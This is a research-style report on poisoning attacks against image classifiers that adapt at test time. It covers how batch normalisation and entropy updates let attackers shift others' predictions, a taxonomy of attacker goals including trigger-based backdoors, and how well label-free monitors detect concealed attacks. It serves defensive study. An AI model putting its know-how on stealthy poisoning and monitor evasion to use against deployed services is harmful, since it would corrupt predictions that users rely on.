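# Attacker goals against models that adapt at test time, and how the goal affects detection

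## How test-time adaptation lets one user's input change another's prediction

Test-time adaptation (TTA) techniques keep updating a trained machine-learning model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives for classification. They aim to recover accuracy when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which usually process images in batches and use each batch to make one update. If a single service handles images from many people, one person's image can therefore change the prediction another person receives. Researchers have studied this as a security problem since 2023.

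### Why a model adapts during use

A roadside camera might use a classifier trained to tell cars from lorries on photographs from clear days. In fog, the vehicles and their correct labels stay the same, but contrast drops and the values inside the network drift out of the range they had during training. This kind of mismatch is called distribution shift. The foggy camera is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes, p(x) ≠ q(x), while the relation between input and label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) points out that deep networks under covariate shift make more mistakes and make them with disproportionately high confidence.

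Retraining on foggy pictures would help, but somebody has to collect and label them first, and the camera has to keep working in the meantime. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) note in *Tent* that a vendor may also ship a model without its training data, for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing the data during use may take too much computation. They therefore propose fully test-time adaptation, which needs only the trained model and the unlabelled inputs.

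Test-time adaptation is usually evaluated on three sets of corrupted images: CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. They are made from the standard evaluation images of CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes) by applying 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, Wang and colleagues found that adaptation reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 67.2% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C.

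Gains of that size explain why an operator would accept a model that changes while in use, but they do not extend to every shift. Nado and colleagues had mixed results on more natural changes in the data, and when Wang and colleagues moved a model from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, adaptation raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The papers on attacks also use different severities from the same three collections, so their error rates are rarely comparable, even when the dataset name is the same.

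### One update, step by step

A busy service groups incoming images into batches whether or not its model adapts. Nado and colleagues note that graphics processors and similar chips are most efficient when they process hundreds or thousands of examples at once.

The images then pass through the network layer by layer. In many image classifiers, batch-normalisation layers rescale the internal values, called activations. For an activation h in one channel of such a layer the computation is

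z = (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε), followed by output = γz + β

where μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network acquired in training. In a conventional deployment μ and σ² are fixed numbers left over from training. An adapting model of the common kind throws them away and computes both afresh from the batch in hand. If fog has pushed every activation in a channel downwards, the new mean is lower too, and subtracting it puts the values back roughly where the later layers can use them.

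At the end of this pass, the model has a set of class probabilities for every image. Prediction entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the classes, measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two classes, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69 and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.33 (using natural logarithms). Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct and that heavier corruption went with higher entropy. They use these findings to justify entropy as a substitute for labels. The adaptation step moves γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average entropy. With a single image, the step could trivially lower entropy by putting all the probability on the class that already leads. But all the images in a batch share the same γ and β, so the change has to work for them jointly, and an attacker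 exploits this sharing.

Pseudo-labelling is the main alternative to entropy minimisation, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). It uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels and updates the parameters to fit those predictions.

Finally, the service returns its predictions, and the order of these steps determines which batch the update affects first. In the default version of Wang and colleagues, the predictions go out before γ and β change, so the change affects only the next batch. The attack literature mostly assumes that the update comes first. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a service in which the model updates on a batch and then classifies that same batch with the updated parameters.

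Eight methods recur in the experiments. TeBN (test-time batch normalisation), from Nado and colleagues, recomputes the mean and variance without updating any parameters. TENT, from Wang and colleagues, adds the entropy step. RPL fits the model to pseudo-labels using a loss function that tolerates wrong labels better than the standard one. EATA updates only on images whose entropy is below a preset threshold because, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, its developers found that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes SAR as looking for a flat region of the entropy surface, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the entropy. According to Nguyen and Nguyen, DeYO regularises the adaptation through a distributional entropy.

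The last two methods, CoTTA and ROID, slow the drift away from the original model. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its experiments. CoTTA trains a student model on each batch and keeps a teacher model whose parameters are a slow moving average of the student's. It also uses altered copies of the inputs and randomly resets some parameters to their original values. ROID gives more weight to predictions that are certain and varied, and it continually blends the adapting model with the original one. Their designers intended these safeguards to handle ordinary noise and accumulating errors. Whether they also stop a deliberate attacker depends on the attack.

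### A worked example with four activations

Suppose four images, A to D, share a batch, and one channel of one layer gives them the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is also 5 and its square root is 2.24. Image C, with an activation of 6, gets the normalised value (6 − 5) / 2.24 = 0.45.

Now the sender of image D alters it so that its activation is 16, while A, B and C stay the same. The mean rises to 7, the variance to 29 and its square root to 5.39.

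| Image | Activation before | Normalised before | Activation after | Normalised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.34 | 2 | −0.93 |
| B | 4 | −0.45 | 4 | −0.56 |
| C | 6 | 0.45 | 6 | −0.19 |
| D (altered) | 8 | 1.34 | 16 | 1.67 |

Image C has gone from above average to below average. Many networks follow normalisation with a function that replaces every negative number with zero. In such a network, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the value image C passes to the next layer would fall from 0.45 to 0. If the layer had instead used fixed statistics from training, such as a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, image C would have stayed at 0.45 whatever happened to D, and only D's own value would have changed, to 4.92.

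Differentiating the formula shows that, for two different images i and j in a batch of m, a small increase in the activation of j changes the normalised value of i by about −(1 + zᵢzⱼ) / (mσ) per unit. Because m is in the denominator, a small change to one image in a batch of 200 has about a fiftieth of the effect it would have in a batch of four, other things being equal. An attacker compensates for a larger batch by controlling more of it or by altering images more strongly.

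The depth of the network also helps the attacker. Real classifiers have many normalisation layers, each with many channels, and Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) observe in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that disturbing some images alters the statistics of one layer after another. Their attack worked somewhat less well on a network with 16 such layers than on networks with 25 and 28, and they suggest that the layer count explains the difference. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Nguyen and Nguyen express the effect of one image on another's prediction as a gradient. An error measured only on the victim's image has a non-zero derivative with respect to the pixels of another person's image, entirely because of the shared mean and variance.

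### Influence that ends with the batch and influence that lasts

The worked example involved no learning. No parameter moved, and if the next batch contains no altered images, its mean and variance will be clean. Under TeBN, which computes the statistics from nothing each time, the attacker's influence is transient: it ends with the batch. (An implementation that keeps a moving average of the statistics would let it fade over several batches instead.)

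Parameter updates, by contrast, carry over from one step to the next. Each step starts from the values of γ and β that the previous step produced, so a bad update stays in the model until later steps undo it or somebody restores the original. An attacker who exploits these updates can therefore harm users whose images arrive after the last poisoned input (an input submitted to change how the model treats other inputs).

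Researchers disagree about whether a fair test should measure harm through batch statistics or through parameter updates. Wu and colleagues put poisoned inputs into the same batch as their victims. They mostly ignored the parameter update when computing those inputs, reasoning that a single step changes the parameters very little. The attack still worked against services that did update their parameters, so most of its effect came through the batch statistics. Su and colleagues object that tests using inputs tailored to their own batch may measure that batch's normalisation more than the adaptation process, and can overstate the danger. Their own protocol inserts whole batches of poisoned inputs between benign ones, either at regular intervals or within a short period, so it counts only harm that persists in the parameters.

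The objection is reasonable for a service that can put suspicious accounts in separate batches. When a batch contains images from unrelated users, the transient route is a real risk. It is also the harder route to investigate afterwards, because the model shows no sign of the attack once it has processed clean batches.

Removing batch normalisation eliminates only one of the ways a user's input can affect another's prediction. Some networks normalise each image separately, so their activations don't depend on the other images in the batch. But if such a network still takes an entropy step on the whole batch, each image can affect the others' predictions through the shared parameters. Neither effect occurs in models that predict each input independently. These include conventional models with fixed parameters and statistics, as well as methods that adapt to one image at a time and return to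 the original parameters before the next. Wu and colleagues excluded single-image methods from their study for this reason, adding that these methods usually perform worse than batched ones. An operator can therefore prevent users from affecting each other's predictions, but loses some of the accuracy that adaptation was meant to recover.

### Who shares the batch, and what the attacker knows

The setting common to this research is a classification service in which many users share one adapting model. Nguyen and Nguyen divide each batch into benign inputs from ordinary users, victim inputs whose predictions the attacker wants to change, and inputs that the attacker submits. These are roles in the attack and need not correspond to separate accounts or devices. The attacker may want to worsen predictions for everyone in the batch or change only selected ones.

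How much the attacker knows varies widely. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's current parameters, including all changes since deployment. Wu and colleagues assume this, and in their main experiments they also let the attacker read the benign inputs in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker has no access to the training data or training process.

Su and colleagues consider those conditions too generous to the attacker. An adapting model's parameters change continually on the operator's servers, and a cloud service does not normally show one customer what another has sent. Their attacker is grey-box and knows only the architecture and the initial parameters, which is realistic when the operator started from a well-known public model. Every query counts against the attacker's budget, and the whole attack takes place while the service is running. The attacker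 sees the predictions for its own queries and uses them to keep a local copy of the model close to the one in service. Nguyen and Nguyen also assume a grey-box attacker, one that works from the initial model alone and does not know which adaptation method the operator has chosen.

| | Wu and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Current parameters | Architecture, initial parameters, answers to own queries | Architecture and initial parameters |
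| Sight of other users' inputs | Yes, in the main tests | No | No |
| Attacker's share of inputs | 0.5% to 64% of a batch of 200 | 50% of the test stream | 50% of a batch of 200 by default; 10% to 50% in variants |
| Position of poisoned inputs | Same batch as the victims | Batches placed among benign ones | Same batch as the victims |

The third row matters as much as the first. The grey-box papers assume an attacker who knows less but, by default, controls half of the traffic, or 100 images in a batch of 200. That share would be hard to obtain and hard to hide on a large public service, but it is more plausible on a small one or at a quiet hour. An attacker also can't usually count on landing in the victim's batch. Wu and colleagues also tested random assignment, where the attacker has to supply 5% of everything the service receives to make up 5% of the victim's batch on average.

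The attacks also differ in how much they may alter an image. Wu and colleagues allow any valid image in their main tests, however odd it looks, and treat camouflage as an extra condition. Nguyen and Nguyen let each pixel value change by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### Evasion, training-data poisoning and the difference here

Attacks on adapting models are closely related to two older kinds of attack. In one of these, the evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a model that has finished training misclassifies it. For example, changing a few pixels can make a classifier mistake one object for another. The attacker has to control the image that the model gets wrong. An attack on an adapting model can work even if the victim's image is unaltered, and the victim may have no dealings with the attacker beyond using the same service at the same time.

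In training-data poisoning, the attacker slips manipulated examples into the data a model will learn from, which exposes everyone who later uses the model. But the attacker needs access to the training set and has to wait for training to happen. An attack on TTA avoids both requirements, because the attacker submits unlabelled inputs as any other user would and the model changes within a batch or two. Wu and colleagues add that operators may not actively monitor the data that arrives at test time. The usual precautions against poisoning, vetting the training set and verifying the released model, don't prevent this attack, because the training set and the model can both be clean on the day of deployment.

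## The kinds of goal an attacker can have

An attacker's goal specifies which inputs the model should get wrong and whether any wrong label will do or only a particular one. All of these goals exploit the same underlying weakness. Wu and colleagues pursue three goals with one procedure, changing only the loss function, the quantity the attacker tries to minimize by adjusting the poisoned inputs.

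### Four goals in words and symbols

Let B be the inputs that other people submit, in the attacker's batch or a later one. Each input x has a true label y(x). The adapting model gives x the label f₀(x) without an attack and f₁(x) under attack. The victims V are the inputs in B that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and t is a wrong label that the attacker picks in advance.

An untargeted attack makes everybody a victim:

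V = B, and f₁(x) ≠ y(x) for as many x as possible

An untargeted attacker tries to raise the model's error rate on benign inputs, and doesn't need to cause any particular wrong label or keep any behavior unchanged. Success is measured against the same service's error rate when nobody attacks it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about individual victims. In Cong, He and colleagues (2023), *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, the attacker sees neither the model's parameters nor its answers and knows only what sort of images the model was trained on. *R.I.P* (2024) describes another untargeted attack, also without inside knowledge of the model, that reuses the model's incorrect predictions until the model collapses.

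The definition uses the true label y(x), which an attacker would not normally have. Wu and colleagues give their attacker the true labels. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, object that even a malicious insider would see only the model's predictions, and they design an untargeted attack that works without labels.

A saboteur or a competitor gains from degrading a model's overall accuracy, because the broken service itself benefits them. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that general degradation offers a rational attacker little concrete benefit, which is true of an attacker who wants a specific wrong answer. Cong and colleagues point out that models that adapt at test time have uses in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, where a general loss of accuracy could have severe consequences.

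A single-input targeted attack has one victim, v:

V = {v}, and f₁(v) = t

The attacker leaves v unaltered, and the harm falls on whoever relies on the prediction for v. In the basic version, nothing else has to stay the same. Because one input either receives the label or doesn't, researchers repeat the attack and report the share of trials that succeed. The attacker can gain a lot if a single decision matters, such as whether an automated check approves a particular photograph. But the loss function that Wu and colleagues use includes the victim's image, so their attacker needs a copy of the image.

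A class-wise targeted attack applies to a whole category c:

V = {x in B : y(x) = c}, and f₁(x) = t for every x in V

Nguyen and Nguyen give the example of an attack that makes a model read every stop sign as a "go" sign. The attack harms everyone who submits an image of that class, and its success is measured as the share of those images that receive the label t. This suits an attacker who profits from one kind of mistake and doesn't care whose images are misclassified. The definition places no condition on the other classes.

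In a trigger-selective attack, a mark chosen by the attacker decides who the victims are:

V = {x in B : x carries the trigger}, with f₁(x) = t inside V and f₁(x) ≈ f₀(x) outside it

The trigger may be a patch on an object in front of a camera, or a digital marker in content that the attacker supplies and another application submits. The trigger therefore alters the victim's input, unlike in a single-input attack, although the attacker never sees the resulting image. Nguyen and Nguyen's formal definition requires every triggered input to receive the label t, while their experiments report the share that does. The attacker can choose which objects the model gets wrong, whatever their class.

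This gain has a limit. In a conventional backdoor attack, the attacker manipulates a model during training so that it misclassifies inputs with a trigger, and the flaw stays in the model. But Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker has to share a batch with the victims, and so must keep sending inputs for as long as the trigger is supposed to work.

| Goal | Victims | Chosen label? | Success measure | Expected trace in the outputs |
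|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | All benign inputs | No | Error rate on benign inputs, against the rate without an attack | Broad change in labels and confidence; sometimes one label takes over |
| Single-input targeted | One unaltered input | Yes | Share of trials in which the input receives the label | One changed label, plus any side effects on the rest of the batch |
| Class-wise targeted | Every input of one class | Yes | Share of the class that receives the label | Chosen label too common, victims' class too rare |
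| Trigger-selective | Inputs with the trigger, from any class | Yes | Share of triggered inputs that receive the label | Slight excess of the chosen label, in proportion to the number of triggered inputs |

Combining the four sets of victims with the two options for the label gives eight possible goals, of which the table lists four. The goals it omits include making one class receive any wrong label and making every input receive the same label.

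An operator can't always tell from the outputs which goal the attacker had. Su and colleagues found that if an attacker only pushes poisoned inputs away from their correct labels, the inputs tend towards whichever wrong class the model is most confident about. The adapting model then quickly becomes biased towards that class and collapses. The operator would see one label dominate the outputs, as if the attacker had chosen it, when the attacker only wanted errors.

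### Concealment as an added requirement

An attacker with any of these goals may also want to avoid notice by hiding the poisoned inputs, the volume of traffic, and the effect on other people's predictions. Wu and colleagues camouflage the poisoned inputs in some tests by limiting the change to each pixel or by imitating photographs with snow or fog. Cong and colleagues address traffic when they say that an attacker must watch the number of queries. Of the three, the effect on other people's predictions depends most on the goal.

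Wu and colleagues address this effect with what they call a stealthy targeted attack. Their attacker minimises

L(v, t) + ω · L(other benign inputs, their true labels)

where L is a loss that is small when the model gives an input the label written beside it. The weight ω sets how much the attacker cares about the bystanders. With ω = 0 this is the ordinary single-input attack, and a larger ω puts more emphasis on keeping the other predictions correct.

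Nguyen and Nguyen use a different second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for bystanders with and without the attack. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The attacker computes the term on its own images, which stand in for those of other users.

The two terms can reward opposite outcomes. Suppose the adapting model would mistake a cat for a dog without any attack. The term in Wu and colleagues' loss rewards the attacker for correcting the mistake, while Nguyen and Nguyen's rewards leaving it alone. An operator without true labels can't tell that the correction is an improvement but may notice that the outputs have changed. Nguyen and Nguyen's version is therefore closer to what a monitor without labels could check, and it doesn't require the attacker to know any bystander's true label.

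Even an untargeted attack can be concealed in this label-free sense. If a batch contains 20 cats and 20 dogs and the model swaps the two labels without changing its confidence, all 40 predictions are wrong, but the predicted label counts and the entropies don't change. This case is contrived, and an attacker might not be able to produce it, but it shows that unchanged statistics don't guarantee correct predictions.

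A class-wise attack is harder to hide because it changes how often the model predicts each label. With ten equally common classes, moving all of one class to another raises the chosen label's share from 10% to 20% and reduces the original label's share to zero. Nguyen and Nguyen call such distortion inevitable, although an attacker could offset it with a second attack that moves other inputs in the opposite direction.

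### How published classifications disagree

Researchers agree on what an untargeted goal is, though some call it indiscriminate, but they disagree about what "targeted" means. Wu and colleagues use it for attacks on one crucial input. Cong and colleagues use it for poisoning that makes a model behave abnormally on a specific input class, and they don't require the attacker to choose a label. They treat backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, which is awkward because a trigger can mark inputs from several classes at once. Their definitions come from a summary of attacks on training data, and their own attack is untargeted.

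Su and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, by access to other users' inputs, and by whether the attack happens before or during adaptation. They mostly don't address the attacker's goal. Nguyen and Nguyen classify attacks by goal, but their classification of earlier work is hard to reconcile with those papers.

| Attack | Goal in the original paper | Classification by Nguyen and Nguyen |
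|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One chosen input, with or without concealment; or all benign inputs | Targeted, global or class-wise |
| Cong and colleagues | Overall performance | Untargeted, global |
| Su and colleagues | Errors on all benign inputs | Targeted, global or class-wise |
| Rifat and colleagues | Errors on all benign inputs | Targeted, global or class-wise |

Three of the four rows don't match. Rifat and colleagues write that their attacker aims to degrade benign predictions indiscriminately. Nguyen and Nguyen also list that attack as grey-box, but Rifat and colleagues assume a white-box attacker by default and test a grey-box one as a variant. The row for Cong and colleagues does match, but Nguyen and Nguyen's introduction cites the same paper as an example of a class-wise targeted attack.

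There may be reasons for some of these classifications. One version of Su and colleagues' attack assigns a specific wrong class to the poisoned inputs of each class, which looks like class-wise targeting. But the attacker uses those labels to design its own images, and the attack is still scored by the error on everyone else's images. As for Wu and colleagues, Nguyen and Nguyen argue that forcing some inputs towards a label also moves similar inputs towards it. On that view, an attack on one input could count as class-wise because it also affects similar inputs. That would classify the attack by its outcome, which would require measuring how many similar inputs move towards the label.

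This matters for judging what was new in 2026. Nguyen and Nguyen present earlier targeted attacks as class-wise and therefore conspicuous, and their own as the first to select individual inputs. But an attack on one chosen input already existed in 2023, as did a variant meant to avoid affecting the other inputs. Their argument about conspicuous output doesn't apply to that attack, because one changed label in a batch with 160 benign images is 0.6% of the total. An operator could notice a single-input attack in the outputs only through its side effects on the other 159 images, if at all.

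Nguyen and Nguyen made a narrower but still considerable contribution in 2026 by bringing backdoors, already familiar from attacks on training data, to models that are clean when the operator deploys them. The attacker selects victims with a trigger and so doesn't need a copy of any victim's image. The attacker can affect several victims from different classes together, and a grey-box attacker can pursue both success and concealment.

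### Why success rates for different goals are not comparable

The term "attack success rate" (ASR) covers at least two calculations. An untargeted attack is usually scored by

E = number of benign inputs with any wrong label / number of benign inputs

and a targeted one by

S = number of victims with the label t / number of victims

Wu and colleagues attacked the same kind of model on CIFAR-10-C with two different goals, each time using 40 poisoned inputs in a batch of 200. With TeBN as the adaptation method, the single-input attack succeeded in 92.8% of trials, while the untargeted attack raised the error rate from 10.7% to 28.0%. Which result is worse depends on what the attacker wanted, and the percentages can't be compared directly, because the single-input attack has one intended victim among the 160 benign images, while the untargeted attack adds about 28 errors across them.

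The baseline success rates also differ. Su and colleagues define attack success rate as the classification error on benign inputs, so it is never close to zero. Without an attack, it already ranges from 16% to 21% on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the adaptation method. In Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments on the same dataset, the success rate without an attack is about 3%, because a triggered input rarely receives the attacker's chosen label by chance. A 20% success rate could therefore mean no harm under Su and colleagues' definition but a substantial effect under Nguyen and Nguyen's.

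Requiring a particular label also makes an untargeted attack look weak. Rifat and colleagues' attack raised the error of a model using TENT from 19.7% to 38.0% on CIFAR-10-C. When Nguyen and Nguyen ran the original form of that attack against TENT, with a faint wave pattern across the image as the trigger, it scored 6.7%. If a model misclassifies 38% of inputs and the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label receives about 4% of inputs. This is only a rough estimate, because the two experiments differ in other respects, including the attacker's share of the batch, but 6.7% is about what one should expect from an attack that doesn't aim at a particular label. Nguyen and Nguyen evidently saw the problem, since their main comparison uses versions of the older attacks that they had rebuilt for triggers.

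Success rates for two targeted attacks can also be hard to compare. Wu and colleagues draw a new victim and a new wrong label at random for each trial. Their figure averages over easy and hard combinations, so an attacker with one specific image and label may do better or worse. Nguyen and Nguyen add a trigger to 5% of inputs and target the same label for all of them. In their tests, a larger share of triggered inputs generally raised the success rate, since more of the batch then pushed the model in the same direction. Their rate therefore depends partly on the number of victims, which is always one in a single-input attack.

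## What an operator can see without true labels

Researchers can score an attack on an adapting model because their test images come with correct labels, but an operator's images don't. A hospital may wait weeks for the diagnosis that shows whether a model's prediction from an X-ray was right, and perhaps nobody will ever check a roadside camera's vehicle counts. Even when labels do arrive, they come long after an attack on a single batch has ended.

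Without true labels, an operator could estimate a model's accuracy from its average confidence, or by testing the adapted model on labelled images kept from the training conditions. Neither method works well. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) measured the error in both estimates. When a TENT model adapted to one corruption of CIFAR-100-C after another, average confidence was off by 58 percentage points, because the model grew more confident as it failed. The labelled images were better at revealing failures. But on models adapting to a single corruption, they were off by 18 to 30 points on average, depending on the dataset, because accuracy on clear images is a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted ones.

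An operator could also add a few labelled images to live batches, where they would go through the same normalisation as users' images. That might expose an untargeted attack, but not a trigger-selective one, because the operator's images don't carry the trigger. That leaves label-free monitors, which use only the model's inputs, outputs and internal values.

### Counting the predicted labels

The simplest monitor counts how often the model predicts each label. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gave this practice a mathematical basis. Its example is a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same classifier predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, so the patient population must have changed.

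This is a case of label shift: the classes become more or less frequent, but each class looks the same as before. The share of predictions that go to label j is then

q(ŷ = j) = Σᵢ p(ŷ = j | y = i) · q(y = i)

where q(y = i) is the current true share of class i, and p(ŷ = j | y = i) is how often the classifier gives inputs of class i the label j. The operator can measure the second quantity in advance on labelled data. Take a classifier that is right 90% of the time on both cars and lorries. If cars rise from 50% to 60% of the traffic, the "car" predictions rise from 50% to 58%, and the operator can solve the equation backwards to recover the 60%.

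Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the predicted class shares change if and only if the true shares do. The proof requires a fixed classifier, training data that includes every class, and an invertible confusion matrix (the table of the classifier's right and wrong answers). A classifier that guesses at random fails the last condition because its predictions split evenly whatever the traffic.

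*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting changes in inputs and in class frequencies. The method that worked best in its tests passed old and new data through an already trained classifier, then used a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of outputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. Nguyen and Nguyen cite both papers to justify using prediction statistics to measure how well an attack is concealed, which they call distributional stealth.

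These papers support watching an adapting model's outputs, but they don't establish what a change in those outputs means. Adaptation alters the classifier and fog alters how each class looks, so two of the proof's conditions fail. The argument about the pneumonia classifier also fails, because a sudden rise in one predicted label could come from a change in the patients or in the model. If an attacker changed the model's predictions, an operator who applied the equation would wrongly conclude that the patients had changed.

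### A batch of 200, by arithmetic

This example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how visible an attack is in the label counts. The figures were calculated for this report, not measured in an experiment. The batch holds 200 inputs, 20 from each of ten classes, and the model labels them all correctly when there is no attack. The divergence of the observed label shares q from the normal shares p is Σ q ln(q / p), in nats.

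| | Target label | Other labels | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20 | 20 each | 0 |
| One whole class sent to the target | 40 | One at 0, eight at 20 | 0.139 |
| Ten triggered inputs, one per class, sent to the target | 29 | 19 each | 0.010 |

In the class-wise case, the divergence is 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139. In the trigger-selective case, the target label gains only nine predictions, because one of the ten triggered inputs already belongs to the target class. The divergence is then 0.145 × ln 1.45 + 0.855 × ln 0.95 = 0.010.

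Real batches don't contain exactly 20 inputs of each class. If each input is drawn independently from ten equally likely classes, chance alone produces an average divergence of about (10 − 1) / (2 × 200), or 0.022. An operator who accepts false alarms on 5% of normal batches would set the threshold at about 0.042. The class-wise attack produces a divergence more than three times that threshold. The trigger-selective attack adds less than half of what chance contributes on average, and the operator would detect it in only about a quarter of batches. Looking for one unusually common label doesn't help much either, because in about one normal batch in four, some label appears at least 29 times by chance.

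Pooling batches makes a steady attack easier to detect because chance variation shrinks while the attack's effect stays the same. Over four batches, or 800 inputs, the threshold falls to about 0.011 and the average contribution from chance falls to about 0.006. The attack adds 0.010, so the total exceeds the threshold and the operator detects the attack about 80% of the time.

The example leaves out the predictions for the attacker's own images, which the operator would normally count too. These images make up half the batch in Nguyen and Nguyen's default setting, so their predicted labels could hide the excess or enlarge it.

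### Honest users can produce the same counts

The four-batch figure assumes that the operator knows the normal label shares and that they stay constant. If one class really rises from 10% to 14.5% of the inputs and the others shrink evenly, the counts look exactly like those of the trigger-selective attack. A road camera's inputs would change by that much whenever lorries became somewhat more common. Pooling more data would make the operator more certain of the change but no better able to tell whether an attack caused it.

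Class frequencies also vary between batches more than they would if the inputs were drawn independently. Neighbouring frames from a camera show the same vehicles, and a clinic may send all its X-rays at once. An operator can allow for this by estimating the normal variation from past batches, but this raises the threshold. Comparing Mondays with earlier Mondays might remove some of the regular variation, but not the variation caused by an outbreak of pneumonia.

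Adaptation also changes the baseline. After a few updates, label counts recorded before deployment no longer describe the current model. When TENT failed on the changing corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, Lee and colleagues saw its predictions concentrate in a few classes, even though nobody was attacking it. Resetting the baseline regularly would account for changes like this that aren't caused by an attack, but an attack that started gently and lasted long enough would also become part of the baseline.

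### The spread of prediction entropy

An attack can leave the label counts alone and still change how certain the predictions are. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore measure entropy distribution drift (EDD), the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of prediction entropy. They define it in words. With the usual first-order distance, the formula is

EDD = ∫ |F₀(h) − F₁(h)| dh

where F₀(h) is the share of non-targeted inputs with an entropy of at most h when the model adapts without an attack, and F₁(h) is the share with the attack. For two equally large sets of inputs, this amounts to sorting both lists of entropies and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. If three inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 without the attack and 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3 with it, the EDD is (0.1 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.13. Because of the sorting, two inputs that exchange entropies leave the EDD at zero.

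A researcher can calculate this by running the same batch with and without the attack. An operator can't, because they have no second run to compare with and don't know which inputs are non-targeted. The nearest practical equivalent is to compare today's entropies with last week's, which also picks up every natural change in between. A low EDD in an experiment therefore means that the attack itself changed the entropies little, and an operator working from past data would find it harder to notice than you would expect from the EDD alone.

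Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, built a monitor for entropy that works on a live stream. It needs a sample of unlabelled images from the training conditions. For each new input, the monitor calculates u, the share of the training-condition entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. The monitor then bets imaginary money against that assumption. Its wealth starts at 1, and each input multiplies it by

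1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where the stake ε, between −2 and 2, depends only on earlier inputs. When nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the wealth is unlikely to grow much. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the monitor runs. But if the entropies rise so that u sits at 0.7, a stake of 1 adds 20% per input, and the wealth passes 20 after 17 inputs.

This speed has both benefits and drawbacks for security. Bar and colleagues report that the test detects even the mildest corruption they tried, a slight change in brightness. Adaptation is meant for shifted inputs, so an alarm that responds to any difference would often be sounding before an attacker arrived. The method also uses the evidence of a shift to adapt the model, which pulls the entropies back towards their original distribution and slows the growth of the wealth. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a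 change in class frequencies alone might set off the monitor, because some classes are harder than others and a different mix of classes gives a different mix of entropies.

For a trigger-selective attack, the signal would be weak. If the entropy of 5% of the inputs fell from typical values to the lowest possible, the average of u would fall from 0.5 to 0.475. By rough arithmetic, even with the best fixed stake, it would take about 800 inputs to turn 1 into 20, again four batches of 200. Bar and colleagues did not include an attacker in their main experiments. In their main ImageNet experiments, they also adapted to one image at a time, using networks that don't share normalisation statistics across a batch.

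### Agreement between an input and its copy

A classifier that recognises a lorry should usually still recognise it after a small crop or a flip. If the two predictions differ more often than they used to, something has made the model less stable. Nguyen and Nguyen's second measure, augmentation disagreement inconsistency (ADI), follows this idea. Let D₀ be the share of non-targeted inputs whose label differs from that of their augmented copy under benign adaptation, and D₁ the same share under attack. Then

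ADI = |D₁ − D₀|

If 10 of 100 inputs disagree with their copies without an attack and 28 disagree under attack, the ADI is 18 percentage points. The verbal definition would also fit a version that counts every input whose agreement changed in either direction. If the original 10 began to agree with their copies and 28 others began to disagree, that version would give 38. Anyone comparing an ADI with a published value therefore needs to know which version the researchers calculated.

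ADI has the same practical problem as EDD because the operator never observes D₀ for the batch in question. The operator can track D₁ over time, but this requires running the model on extra copies.

Lee and colleagues use a related signal to estimate accuracy. Their method, AETTA, leaves the input alone and disturbs the network, switching off random parts of its intermediate outputs (a technique called dropout) and counting how often the label changes over ten such runs. Under certain assumptions about the model's calibration, the rate of disagreement equals the error rate. A failing model violates these assumptions by being confidently wrong, so the method adds a correction for batches whose predictions bunch into few classes:

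estimated error = (E / ln K)⁻³ × disagreement rate

Here K is the number of classes and E is the entropy of the batch's average prediction. E reaches its maximum, ln K, when the classes are evenly represented. Lee and colleagues chose the exponent by experiment.

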